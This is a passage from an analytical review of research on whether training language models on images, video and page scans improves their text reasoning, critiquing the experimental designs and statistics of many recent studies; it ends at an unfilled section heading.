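Physical common sense is a clearer problem for the selective-gain prediction. It was tested with a spatial subset of PIQA, in which models choose which of two methods would achieve an everyday goal. The model with images finished ahead of the padding model, 61.18 to 57.53 per cent, but it had been behind at each of the previous five tests, and the padding model's average over the whole of training was slightly higher. On the full PIQA benchmark, the text-only model, the padding model and the model with images finished within a point of one another. One possible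 reason is that people write a great deal about how to use everyday objects, so text already covers most of what the benchmark tests. Another is that the training images were stills, and a still photo of a hammer shows little of what happens when someone swings it.

Correct answers can also overstate how well a model reasons about space. The largest model trained with images once named the right object at the end of a route after getting several steps of the route wrong. The researchers checked the written reasoning of all twelve models on eight problems and found it consistent for only 13 of the 27 correct answers. At the largest size, the model trained with images got four of the eight problems right and the padding model got two, but each had only two answers supported by sound reasoning. Eight problems are too few to rank the models.

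### Could captions explain the spatial gain?

Wu and colleagues also found a spatial gain. On two text-only tasks, one about mazes and one about maps, their largest text-only model scored 35.95 per cent, while a model of the same size whose training included 75 billion multimodal tokens scored 41.43. The lead was 9.1 points at 590 million active parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion, although they describe it as growing with model size. Shortly before the end of its training, the largest text-only model had scored 40.28 per cent. If it had kept that score, the final lead would have been about one point.

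Some of that 5.5-point lead may come from the captions. In the padding comparison, where both models had the captions, the lead on the same two tasks was smaller, at about 2.9 points. The researchers prompted the models differently in the two studies, so the gap between these figures is not a reliable estimate of how much the captions contributed. But it makes sense that captions would help, because they often include the locations of objects.

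The padding design may also be biased. Web documents refer to their pictures with phrases like "the one on the left", and the padding model has to learn from these phrases without the pictures. That might slightly weaken its grasp of spatial language and so exaggerate the benefit of images. The text-only model in the earlier study does not have this problem, and it still scored lower than the model with images. Each design therefore makes up for a weakness in the other, and the results of both suggest a small spatial gain. However, they do not independently confirm each other, because both comparisons use the same model with images.

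### What multimodal data costs in text performance

Adding 75 billion tokens to a fixed amount of text also adds compute. A developer who cares only about text could have spent that compute on a larger model or on more text instead. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much total compute a multimodal model needs to reach the same loss on text as a text-only model:

required compute = (1 + r) × Γ × C₀

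C₀ is the text-only model's compute, and r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token. Γ is the text training the multimodal model needs, as a fraction of what the text-only model needs. The researchers estimated Γ from curves fitted to their models' loss, assuming the developer picks the best model size for each budget.

| Multimodal tokens per text token (r) | Γ | Extra compute to match text-only loss |
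|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% |

The extra compute for the three mixtures would be 10, 20 and 30 per cent if multimodal tokens neither helped nor harmed a model's learning of text, and zero if they were as useful as ordinary text. The estimates fall between these values and imply that each unit of compute used on multimodal data replaced about 0.50 units of text training in the first mixture, 0.46 in the second and 0.37 in the third.

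The models therefore did learn something about text from multimodal data, but the padding experiment suggests that they learned it from the words. At the same ratio of 0.3, replacing every picture with blank tokens left the loss on ordinary text unchanged. If the models had learned it from the pictures, removing them should have raised the loss.

Plain text was the better use of compute for predicting text at every ratio the researchers tried. This could change for a developer who has run out of good text, since a token that helps a third or half as much as a text token still helps. But the broad-gain prediction is about what pictures add to reasoning, and here they seem to have added nothing to the prediction of ordinary text.

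### Raw video

Wu and colleagues computed their loss only on text in both studies, so the models never had to predict anything visual. Tong and colleagues also trained models to predict images and video frames. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of multimodal data. One of the mixtures added only raw video without text, so captions could not influence the result.

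Tong and colleagues measured performance on text by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On held-out text from the same web corpus, DCLM, the model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. The model trained with a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of movement did slightly worse than the text-only model, and the one trained with captioned images did worst. Tong and colleagues attribute the worse results to the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web text, and conclude that visual data does not itself harm performance on text.

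That is encouraging for anyone building a multimodal model, but it offers little support for the prediction of broad gains. Doubling the training tokens with video only slightly improved performance on familiar text. On Notes, an in-house corpus less like the training data, training on every multimodal mixture gave worse results than training on text alone. Bisk and colleagues expected the reverse because they thought perception would help most with rare and unfamiliar cases.

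Whether multimodal training helped also depended on the network's architecture. In a separate set of runs at 10²¹ operations, dense networks (those without mixtures of experts) reached a DCLM perplexity of 13.3 with multimodal training and 13.6 with text alone, where lower is better. With mixtures of experts, multimodal training did worse, at 12.3 against 12.0 for text alone. Because the effect changes sign with the architecture, it is unlikely to reflect something that thought in general needs.

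These models are all transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which combine information across tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold many of the weights. Tong and colleagues also compared a model whose feed-forward layers handled both text and images with one that had separate feed-forward layers for each. The separate layers reduced text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 (lower is better). If training on images had given the shared weights knowledge useful for text, using separate layers should have lost some of that knowledge. The improvement suggests that images were mostly taking up capacity that text could have used, although separate layers also give the model more weights in total. This result also qualifies their video experiment, because their default model used separate layers, which left fewer ways for video to improve its text.

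### Learning to navigate

Raw video helped much more with a visual task. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict the next view. To test planning, they searched for the sequence of eight movements whose final view, as predicted by the model, looked most like a photo of the goal. They measured how far the planned path was from the true one.

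A model trained on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another comparison, with the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance stopped improving noticeably once navigation data reached about 1 per cent of the mix. The model had apparently learned most of what it needed about movement and changing views from general training.

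This is the clearest benefit of visual training in any of these experiments, and it fits Harnad's expectation that grounding would help in robotics and machine vision. It is also the least surprising, because the model both receives and produces pictures. For the same reason, it is weak evidence on whether training on video improves reasoning in words. Replacing half the navigation data with ordinary text also improved planning, though less than video did, so the benefit was not specific to vision.

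### Adding every modality at once

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares three much stronger models from Alibaba's Qwen team: a text-only model, a vision model and an "omni" model trained on text, images, video and audio. Each had 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active. The team says it gave all three the same training schedule, matched their compute and used the same data for the modalities they shared.

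The omni model and the text-only model scored nearly the same on text. The omni model scored 81.69 against 81.24 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 60.42 against 60.84 on MATH, and 83.53 against 83.79 on the BBH reasoning tasks. Its biggest lead was on EvalPlus, a coding test, at 73.96 against 69.70, but it trailed by about a point on another coding test, MultiPL-E. Averaged over all 13 text benchmarks, it led by about 0.7 points, half of which came from EvalPlus. The Qwen team concluded that they "do not observe measurable gains in language ability" from adding visual or audio signals, but they found that adding text substantially improved vision and audio. Researchers at Meta examined transfer in both directions in an August 2026 study.

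The comparison cannot separate the effect of pictures from the effect of sound, because the team reports no text scores for the vision model. Adding other modalities to the same text would normally require more compute, and the report does not explain how the team kept compute equal. The team says the released model's language component started from the weights of Qwen3, an existing text model. If the omni model in the comparison started the same way, its near-equal scores would mainly show that multimodal training had preserved the text model's existing abilities. The team also tested only one model size because of the cost.

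Released models are an even worse guide, because their post-training differs. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons at length before answering scored 73.7, while its text-only counterpart scored 85.0. Among the versions that answer more directly, the omni model led by 65.0 to 61.3. These differences are in opposite directions, and both are larger than almost any in the pretraining comparison. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) shows smaller gaps between a later omni model and what its developers call the text-only counterpart. The omni model scored 83.9 to the other's 85.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.4 to 86.2 on a November 2025 maths competition.

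Qwen3-VL outperforms its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, but in these results most of the lead disappears when developers match the training more closely. This suggests that Qwen3-VL gained more from its extra data and post-training than from visual training.

### How far the results reach

All of these experiments used models with at most about 3 billion active parameters, so a broad gain might still appear in larger ones. Some abilities appear only above a certain size. In the Blocksworld test, models trained with images built towers of five or more blocks only once they reached 874 million parameters. But the measurements show no trend toward a broad gain. The gap in loss on ordinary text stayed near zero at every size, while the gap on captions kept growing as models got larger.

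Chance is a bigger problem for the small positive results than for the null ones. The two studies by Wu and colleagues did not repeat their training runs from different random starting points, so a gain of half a point on general benchmarks, or two points on spatial ones, could come from the pictures or from chance. Several runs at each size would settle this, and they would not cost much at the smaller sizes.

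The models of Wu and colleagues were also tested on the general benchmarks straight after pretraining, with at most a few worked examples in the prompt. The models' best scores on competition maths were around 26 per cent, far below what current systems score after post-training that rewards long chains of reasoning. Perhaps training on images gives a model something that only becomes useful once it learns to reason at length, but none of the matched comparisons tested this.

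LeCun could object most strongly to the training method, because Wu and colleagues trained their models to predict only words, not what happens next in the world. Tong and colleagues trained theirs to predict video, but they sampled it at only one frame per second and reported perplexity on text, not scores on reasoning problems. A stronger test of his view would combine the two approaches, using identical text, a loss for predicting video at a higher frame rate, and tests of mathematics and logic.

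The results also apply only to the kinds of visual data these teams used, mostly web images, their captions and video. Other researchers have reported better text scores after training on images of document pages, which contain writing.

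## Training methods that raised text scores by using images

Wu and colleagues gave their models images in the usual way and trained them only to predict text. A defender of grounding could reply that this is a poor way to teach a model what images contain. Several teams have tried other methods, and their models scored higher on questions without images. But a higher text score supports the broad-gain prediction only if it comes from what the images show about the world. It could also come from notation that images preserve but software garbles when it converts a page to text, or from extra practice at solving problems.

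### An image for every word

Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Vokenization*, started from a shortage of data. Captioned-image datasets held about 120 million tokens, while BERT, a text model that learns by filling in hidden words, had trained on 3.3 billion. Their solution was to attach images to ordinary text. They trained a matching program on captioned photos to score how well an image fits a word in its sentence, then ran it over English Wikipedia and labelled every word with the best match from a stock of 50,000 images. They called these labels "vokens", for visualised tokens. Finally, they trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in hidden words and to name the voken of every word:

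L = L_voken + λ · L_word

In "Vokenization", the BERT model was never given images. Each voken, the image matched to a word, was represented only by one of 50,000 possible labels, so the only visual information the model got was which words shared an image.

Across seven language tests, the average score rose from 79.4 to 82.1. Tan and Bansal gave the text-only model about 10 per cent more training steps to make up for the extra computation used to predict vokens. They also tried other labels on four of the tests. The result on one of the four, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, needs to be considered separately because the text-only model scored strangely low on it, at 83.2, while a model with half as many layers scored 87.1.

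| Label attached to each word | Average of four tests | Average without the odd test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| A random number | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| An image chosen for the word alone | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| The word itself | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| Voken | 88.0 | 87.8 |

Even without the odd test, labelling each word with itself, which involved no images, produced about 40 per cent of the gain. The rest may not have come from the images either. The matching program processed each sentence with an older copy of BERT, already trained on Wikipedia and on a collection of books that Tan and Bansal's own models never had. A voken therefore carried some of the older BERT's information about the sentence. The older BERT averages 87.4 on the same three tests, almost the same as the voken model. When Tan and Bansal chose images using caption word counts instead of BERT, the gain disappeared, though those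 images were probably also a worse fit.

Most of the improvement seems to come from training one text model on what another had already learned, rather than from the images. The one sign of a visual effect is that Tan and Bansal found larger gains on a test with more words for visible things. A comparison using labels made by grouping words according to BERT's representations, with no images, would have settled the question.

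They also tested five existing vision-language models on pure text tasks. None did noticeably better than BERT. The ones that started from BERT's weights and stayed close to them scored about the same as BERT with a little random noise added to its weights.

### Images when text is scarce

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) found a gain more clearly due to images. They trained small language models on 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned images, with captions totaling 100,000 to 50 million tokens. Their vision encoder had been trained on images alone, so it could not be a source of knowledge learned from text.

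With the smaller datasets, models that learned each word separately as a label for a picture were better than caption-only models at judging how related two words are and at predicting features of things, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or moved ahead. The visual models were always worse at identifying parts of speech, and they were worse at judging which verbs are similar, perhaps because the images were stills. Adding the picture to the whole caption barely helped.

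These results fit the selective-gain prediction quite well. The models learned something about concrete nouns from pictures, but the tests covered word meanings, not reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues note that people blind from birth acquire rich meanings for visual words, so sight may not be necessary even for learning word meanings.

The training methods might be why text and images are hard to combine. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child receives, concludes that current architectures do not use several types of input efficiently. In *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) tied images only to a model's early layers, which hold information about individual words. This lowered perplexity by around 5 per cent on several tasks and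 worked better than vokenization.

These gains have not shown up at larger scale. In *More Than Seeing*, models trained on 5,000 times as much ordinary text as the largest dataset in the 2023 study, and the content of the images had almost no effect on their loss on that text. Those models did not use vokens or the 2024 method, so the result doesn't rule out that either would still help. But it makes sense that the benefit would shrink, because a photo of an apple can teach a model much less when the word has appeared in a million training sentences than when it has appeared ten times.

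### Copying a vision model's sense of similarity

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, use images without ever giving them to the language model. Their method builds on the idea that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways. During ordinary text training, they also run batches of captions through the language model and the matching photos through a vision model whose weights stay fixed. They then compare the two sets of internal vectors and train the language model on a combined loss:

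L = L_text + λ · Σ (1 − S)

S is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the batches. With CKA, the measure that worked best, S is high when the same items in a batch have similar vectors in both models. Suppose a batch contains captioned images of a duck, a goose and a fire engine. If the vision model's vectors for the duck and the goose are close together and far from the fire engine's, the loss falls when the language model's vectors for the three captions follow the same pattern.

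Gan and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch, with and without this extra term. Averaged over five runs, CKA raised the mean benchmark score by 1.20 points. The score on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, rose by 4.33 points. That gain alone would account for about 0.7 of the 1.20 points if the mean covers all six benchmarks, or 0.9 if it covers only the five scored by accuracy.

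They also fine-tuned seven larger models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested each on six benchmarks. They tried three measures of similarity, and their table highlights gains from whichever measure did well on a given model and benchmark, such as 2.65 points for Llama-3-8B on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Choosing the best of three after seeing the scores raises the average even if the differences between the three are pure chance. The inflation can be estimated by averaging each measure over all 42 combinations of model and benchmark:

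| Similarity measure | Mean gain, all six tests | GSM8K | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL distillation | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.28 |
| InfoNCE | 0.41 | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| CKA | 0.54 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| Best of the three each time | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.58 |

Choosing the best-scoring measure in each case inflates the gain by about 40 per cent compared with using CKA throughout. The average gain is positive with each of the three measures, so it does not depend on this selection. Gan and colleagues also chose λ by trying several values, which gave their method more attempts than the baseline had. The fine-tuning table gives a single score for each combination and does not report how much scores vary between runs.

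There is decent evidence that something in the trained vision model contributes to the remaining half a point. Gan and colleagues got a smaller improvement when they replaced the trained vision model with an untrained one, and standard regularisers (extra loss terms that discourage extreme weights or representations) did not match their method either. The contribution may not be purely visual, because CLIP, the vision model that helped most, learned from captions and so could pass on knowledge from text. But models that had learned from images alone also beat the baseline on most tests.

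They also point out that the similarity score and the benchmark scores rose together during training, with a correlation above 0.95. This argument seems weaker, because almost anything that improves during training would correlate with benchmark scores.

This result is the best support in this section for the broad-gain prediction, because the gain probably comes partly from visual knowledge and is largest on arithmetic, but the gain is very small. Gan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the method helps most on questions with a hidden physical or spatial aspect, such as where to tie a string to pull a child's swing. Their results fit this poorly, because the gains on common-sense tests are mostly well below those on school maths.

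### Pages as pictures

The reported gains are larger for document images, which the previous section introduced at its end. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on scientific PDFs. One version of each model received text that software had extracted from the pages, about 80 billion tokens in the Qwen runs. The other received images of the same pages, about 20 billion tokens. Both versions also received the same ordinary text and the same fine-tuning afterwards.

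For the pictures, a fixed vision encoder turns each page into a sequence of feature vectors, and software drops the blank areas. The model then predicts the vector for the next patch. Its prediction has to be closer to the right vector than to those of other patches in the batch:

L_page = average of −log pᵢᵢ

Here pᵢᵢ is the probability of matching prediction i to its own target, calculated from the prediction's similarity to every candidate. This is a more demanding use of images than a loss computed only on text.

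Zhang and colleagues tested all the models on text-only questions, and two of them on questions about images as well. These are Qwen 3.5's scores on the text-only tests:

| Test | Starting model | Trained on extracted text | Trained on page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 82.31 | 83.91 | 85.09 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 77.84 | 76.24 | 79.29 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 81.56 | 89.58 | 90.21 |
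| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 14.39 | 15.70 | 16.67 |

Training on page images produced higher scores than training on extracted text on all four text-only tests and for all four models, by an average of 1.7 points. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. But this gap can overstate how much the models gained from the images. On GPQA, more than half of the 3.05-point gap arose because training on extracted text lowered scores below the starting model's. On AIME, training on extracted text produced nearly all of the improvement that page images did.

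The advantage most likely comes from notation and layout. If extraction software turns 10⁻³ into 10-3, a model trained on the result learns something false, and it can learn very little from a table whose columns have run together. Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation. When they sorted test items by amount of visual structure, the two versions did equally well on items that were mostly prose, but the version trained on images did better on items rich in figures, equations and tables. This is suggestive, but because they sorted the test items and not the training pages, it doesn't show which parts of the pages the model learned from.

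Two more training runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would replace the extracted text with the papers' LaTeX source, the code that produces their typeset equations. If that run did as well as the one trained on images, the advantage of images would come from accurate notation. The other would leave out the PDFs, which would show whether badly extracted text was doing harm.

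A page of equations doesn't show the world in the way grounding theories require. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, would be no better off with photographs of its pages. Some figures in scientific papers do show real things, such as cells under a microscope, and a model might learn from those. But Zhang and colleagues say it remains open whether their method would work with natural images or video. Their result is useful for training models because it shows that plain text can be a poor copy of a document, but it provides little evidence about whether thought needs senses.

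### Reinforcement learning on visual problems

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) used it on three kinds of visual task: finding and counting objects, understanding charts and documents, and solving maths and science problems that need an image. The model's text scores also rose afterwards, from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA Diamond, and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2, a test on long documents.

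The team reports only these scores from before and after training, without comparing them to those of a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on text problems, so there is no way to tell how much the images contributed. The team attributes the gains to better calibration on questions that involve extracting structured information. That could be right, but practice may also explain them, because the model had just trained on maths and science problems, and both MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain science questions.

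Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, ran a control that addresses part of this problem. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on about 8,000 physics problems selected because they need their diagrams. Then they repeated the training with every diagram replaced by a black image. On physics problems written entirely in text, the model's accuracy rose from 9.9 to 18.3 per cent after training with the real diagrams, and to 20.9 per cent after training with black images. The model trained with black images also did better on problems presented entirely as pictures, scoring 13.0 per cent against 10.8.

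A problem without its diagram still has words, numbers and sometimes answer options, so the model can practise choosing a physical law and working through the algebra. When Xiang and colleagues also deleted the text, the gains from black images nearly vanished. Real diagrams did help more than black images on some other physics tests. Kimi K2.5 is a far larger model, with about a trillion parameters, and may have learned differently. But practice without any visual information can raise text scores by much more than Kimi's rose, and it is the most likely explanation for Kimi's gain too.

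Visual reinforcement learning can teach a model to use images if it cannot succeed at the tasks without them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes tasks in which the question stays the same while one visual fact changes, so a model cannot work out the answer from the text alone. Models trained on these tasks without the images gained essentially nothing. Models trained with the images also improved at other ways of locating things in pictures. The visual information produced a real gain, but in perception, as the selective-gain prediction implies.

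The pretraining experiments left open the possibility that images help only once a model learns to reason at length. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Apertus 1.5*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model either on text conversations alone or on text plus conversations about images and audio. When the answers came without written reasoning, adding the multimodal conversations left text scores about the same. When the training examples included step-by-step reasoning, the multimodal version scored higher on text on average. It also stayed ahead on maths and reasoning tests through further reinforcement learning on text alone.

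The gain may come from extra practice with worked solutions rather than from the images, though it appears to support grounding. With reasoning included, the multimodal version trained on 27.5 billion tokens and the text version on 10.2 billion, so the multimodal version had far more worked solutions to learn from. Training without written reasoning produced no clear gain even though it also included images, which again suggests that practice was the cause. A fair comparison would give the text version an equal number of worked solutions to problems stated in words.

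## How much text training improves visual reasoning

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August 2026 study from Meta, found that training on text improved a model's handling of images more than training on images improved its text. If language rests on perception, the opposite should happen.

Researchers trained models with 2.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text and captioned stock photographs. In one series of experiments, they fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about images and tested it on benchmarks in four groups: general perception, science and maths questions with pictures, reading text and charts in images, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects. Scores in all four groups rose steadily as they added text.

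Part of this gain is unsurprising, because a model has to understand a question to answer it, and a model that has read only captions will be bad at that. But adding text also reduced the models' error when they generated images with no prompt, which involves no words. The models with more text had more training in total, but the extra training on text could only help with images if some of what they learned from text applied to images too.

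The researchers also tested how image data affects language scores. They fixed the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data, which trains the model to describe pictures. Language scores fell slightly. When they added image-generation data instead, the scores rose and fell slightly with no clear trend. The pattern was the same with three other ways of turning images into tokens.

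Like Tong and colleagues, the researchers blame the slight fall mostly on captions, whose text differs from ordinary text. That is plausible, but another of their experiments suggests captions aren't the only cause. They trained models on equal amounts of text and images, mostly without captions, and varied what the images showed. Compared with training on text alone, images of a single solid colour lowered text perplexity by 0.211 (lower is better) and random noise lowered it by 0.183. Video raised it by 0.052 and real photographs by 0.075. The researchers suggest that complex images compete with text for the network's capacity. Grounding can hardly explain why the solid-colour images helped, since they show almost nothing of the world.

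### Replacing images with text

The Meta team also ran a series with the total fixed at a trillion tokens, so that any extra text replaced visual data. They split the visual data evenly between understanding and generation.

| Text share of training | Visual share | Language accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 46.6 | 37.0 |
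| 70% | 30% | 47.0 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 48.1 | 35.8 |

Replacing two thirds of the visual data with text raised the visual score by more than five points. Even the model trained on 10 per cent visual data scored higher than the one trained on 90 per cent. Scores varied by about a point between neighbouring mixtures for no obvious reason, so the best share of text could be somewhat above or below 70 per cent.

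The team then trained models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens. A mixture of 70 per cent text, 25 per cent image understanding and 5 per cent image generation scored 43.1 on visual understanding and 54.3 on language accuracy, against 41.4 and 52.9 for a mixture of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The first mixture had both more text and less image generation, so it's unclear which change helped. Two of the smaller runs both used 5 per cent image generation, but one moved a fifth of the total training from image understanding to text. Its visual score was 38.5, against 37.8 for the other, a difference within the noise. At those proportions, more text was about as good for visual understanding as more pictures with descriptions.

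One result looks better for grounding theories. A large model trained on text and images together from the start scored 52.9 on language, while a model that received the same amount of visual data only in the last 40 per cent of training scored 51.8. If perception lays a foundation for language, early images should help in this way. But concentrating the images at the end of training leaves less room there for text, so the second model may have forgotten some of what it had learned. In the same study, teaching the skills in separate stages, starting with vision as children do and as Harnad's theory suggests, gave no overall advantage over training on everything together.

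Introducing images late in training did clearly harm vision. Models that had trained longer on text alone showed weaker activity in their image-processing layers and directed less attention to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that it partly explains poor perception in current models.

### From recognising to drawing

Photographs mix many concepts, so the Meta team also rendered about a million scenes of simple coloured shapes. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from either the understanding data or the generation data and left it in the other.

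Knowledge of colours and shapes did not carry over between understanding images and drawing them. A model that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never encountered yellow. Knowledge of size, position and number carried over partly from understanding to drawing, but hardly at all from drawing to understanding, apart from a slight benefit for counting.

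These experiments tested transfer between two visual skills, not transfer to text. They still make it less plausible that visual training improves reasoning broadly, because if what a network learns about yellow from describing pictures doesn't help it draw something yellow, it seems unlikely to help with algebra.

A follow-up experiment may give LeCun's view some support. The researchers put the missing concept back and continued training. Models that had already learned to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy, averaged over this extra training, was 13 to 27 points higher. Learning to generate images had taught the models something useful, but they needed further training to connect it to words.

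### Visual skills from text alone

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) investigated which kinds of text build visual ability. In more than 100 experiments, the researchers pretrained language models on different mixtures of text and then attached a vision encoder. In the main comparisons, every model received the same modest amount of training on images, so differences in visual scores came from the text.

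Code, maths and academic writing improved visual reasoning the most. Scores kept rising until such text made up about 75 per cent of the training mixture. Text that describes what things look like also helped, but a small amount was enough. Of the mixtures compared, the best was about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. The differences among them were modest, with average scores between 30.7 and 32.7.

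The benefit for reasoning appeared with three vision encoders, but the results for perception depended on the encoder. Varied web text helped perception most, and perception scores fell furthest when Han and colleagues removed perception examples from the image training. The models seem to have learned from text how to use visual information more than how to extract it from a picture.

Han and colleagues note that models can "hack" some visual tasks by using language to answer without looking at the picture, so some of the gain from text training may come from better guessing. Guessing can't explain an earlier result they cite. Language models wrote programs that drew scenes, and vision models trained on those drawings then worked on real photographs.

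### Practising in words

Post-training gives a more direct test, because researchers can take a model that already processes images and train it further on text alone. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, describes doing this with reinforcement learning on about 38,000 maths problems and 35,000 programming problems. The model's score rose by 5 points to 70 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, and by 12 points to 52.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the question itself appears inside the image. The team had expected the model to get worse at processing images. The largest gains came on science questions that need reasoning in words. Kimi K2.5's developers likewise used text-only examples to activate visual reasoning.

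A smaller effect appears even without retraining. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) compared a language model's internal state as it processed an answer with and without the worked reasoning before it. The average difference was then added to the internal state of a vision-language model built from the same language model. The average score over six benchmarks, three of them with images, rose from 66.6 to 68.3 for one model and from 67.8 to 69.0 for another. Differences taken from the vision-language models themselves helped less overall, but did slightly better on the three image benchmarks for one of the two models.

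In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first examined where models go wrong with audio and video. They collected simple questions about videos that nine models had all answered correctly, then wrote new questions that required combining the same facts. Average accuracy was only 64 per cent on questions that took two steps and 62 per cent on those that took three. The models had perceived the facts but often failed to combine them.

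Cheng and colleagues then trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on written scripts that describe what happens in a video, including speech and other sounds. The model answered multiple-choice questions that required following people and events from scene to scene. Its average on nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.80 to 49.39. Training on actual audio and video instead raised the average to 47.37 and took more than twice as much computing time. Training on ordinary reasoning and maths questions, with no scripts, raised it to 44.64, so about half the gain from the scripts came from general reasoning practice.

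The text training lowered the model's average on perception tests from 77.37 to 76.41, with declines in all seven scores, while training on audio and video raised the average to 79.07. A short round of audio-visual training after the text training raised the perception average to 78.50 and kept most of the gain in reasoning, with a score of 48.48. These results are close to the selective-gain prediction because sensory data improved perception, while text improved reasoning about what the model had perceived at least as much as sensory data did.

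### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One explanation for why text helps with images is that both kinds of training lead to a similar picture of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

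Their main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture *i*, a vision model picks out the *k* most similar pictures, and a language model trained only on text picks out the *k* captions most similar to the picture's own caption. The score is the share of neighbours on which they agree:

sᵢ = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

With *k* = 10, the average score expected by chance is about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, though the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues also found that models trained on text arrange colours much as human vision does, with similar colours close together.

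They support the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Some learning methods produce vectors whose similarity matches how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures of a dog and a beach occur together as often as their descriptions do. *K* is then the same for pictures and descriptions, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities. The one-to-one assumption is the weak point, because a picture has many possible descriptions. Huh and colleagues also doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

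Critics mainly object that the agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a collection this large, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. When the paper compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead, agreement stayed steady. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The overlap is still real, since even 0.008 is thousands of times what chance would give with 15 million pictures.

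Other studies disagree about how far the convergence goes. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. According to Koepke and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that correcting for network size removes most of the overall similarity but leaves the agreement between near neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that convergence of the overall structure remains an open question.

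Studies disagree about whether language models that resemble vision models also reason better. Huh and colleagues found that language models closer to vision models did better at school maths. Koepke and colleagues found that newer models no longer follow this trend on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for tests of knowledge when the captions are detailed, with a correlation of 0.73 for science questions, but that there is no significant correlation for school maths. If abstract reasoning drew on the same structure as vision, the models best at maths should resemble vision models most.

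Huh and colleagues also inferred that images should help language models, just as text helps vision models. They cited OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4, the same comparison in which Chalmers found a "surprisingly small" benefit. Later experiments provide much stronger evidence that text helps vision models than that images help language models.

### Is the grounding borrowed?

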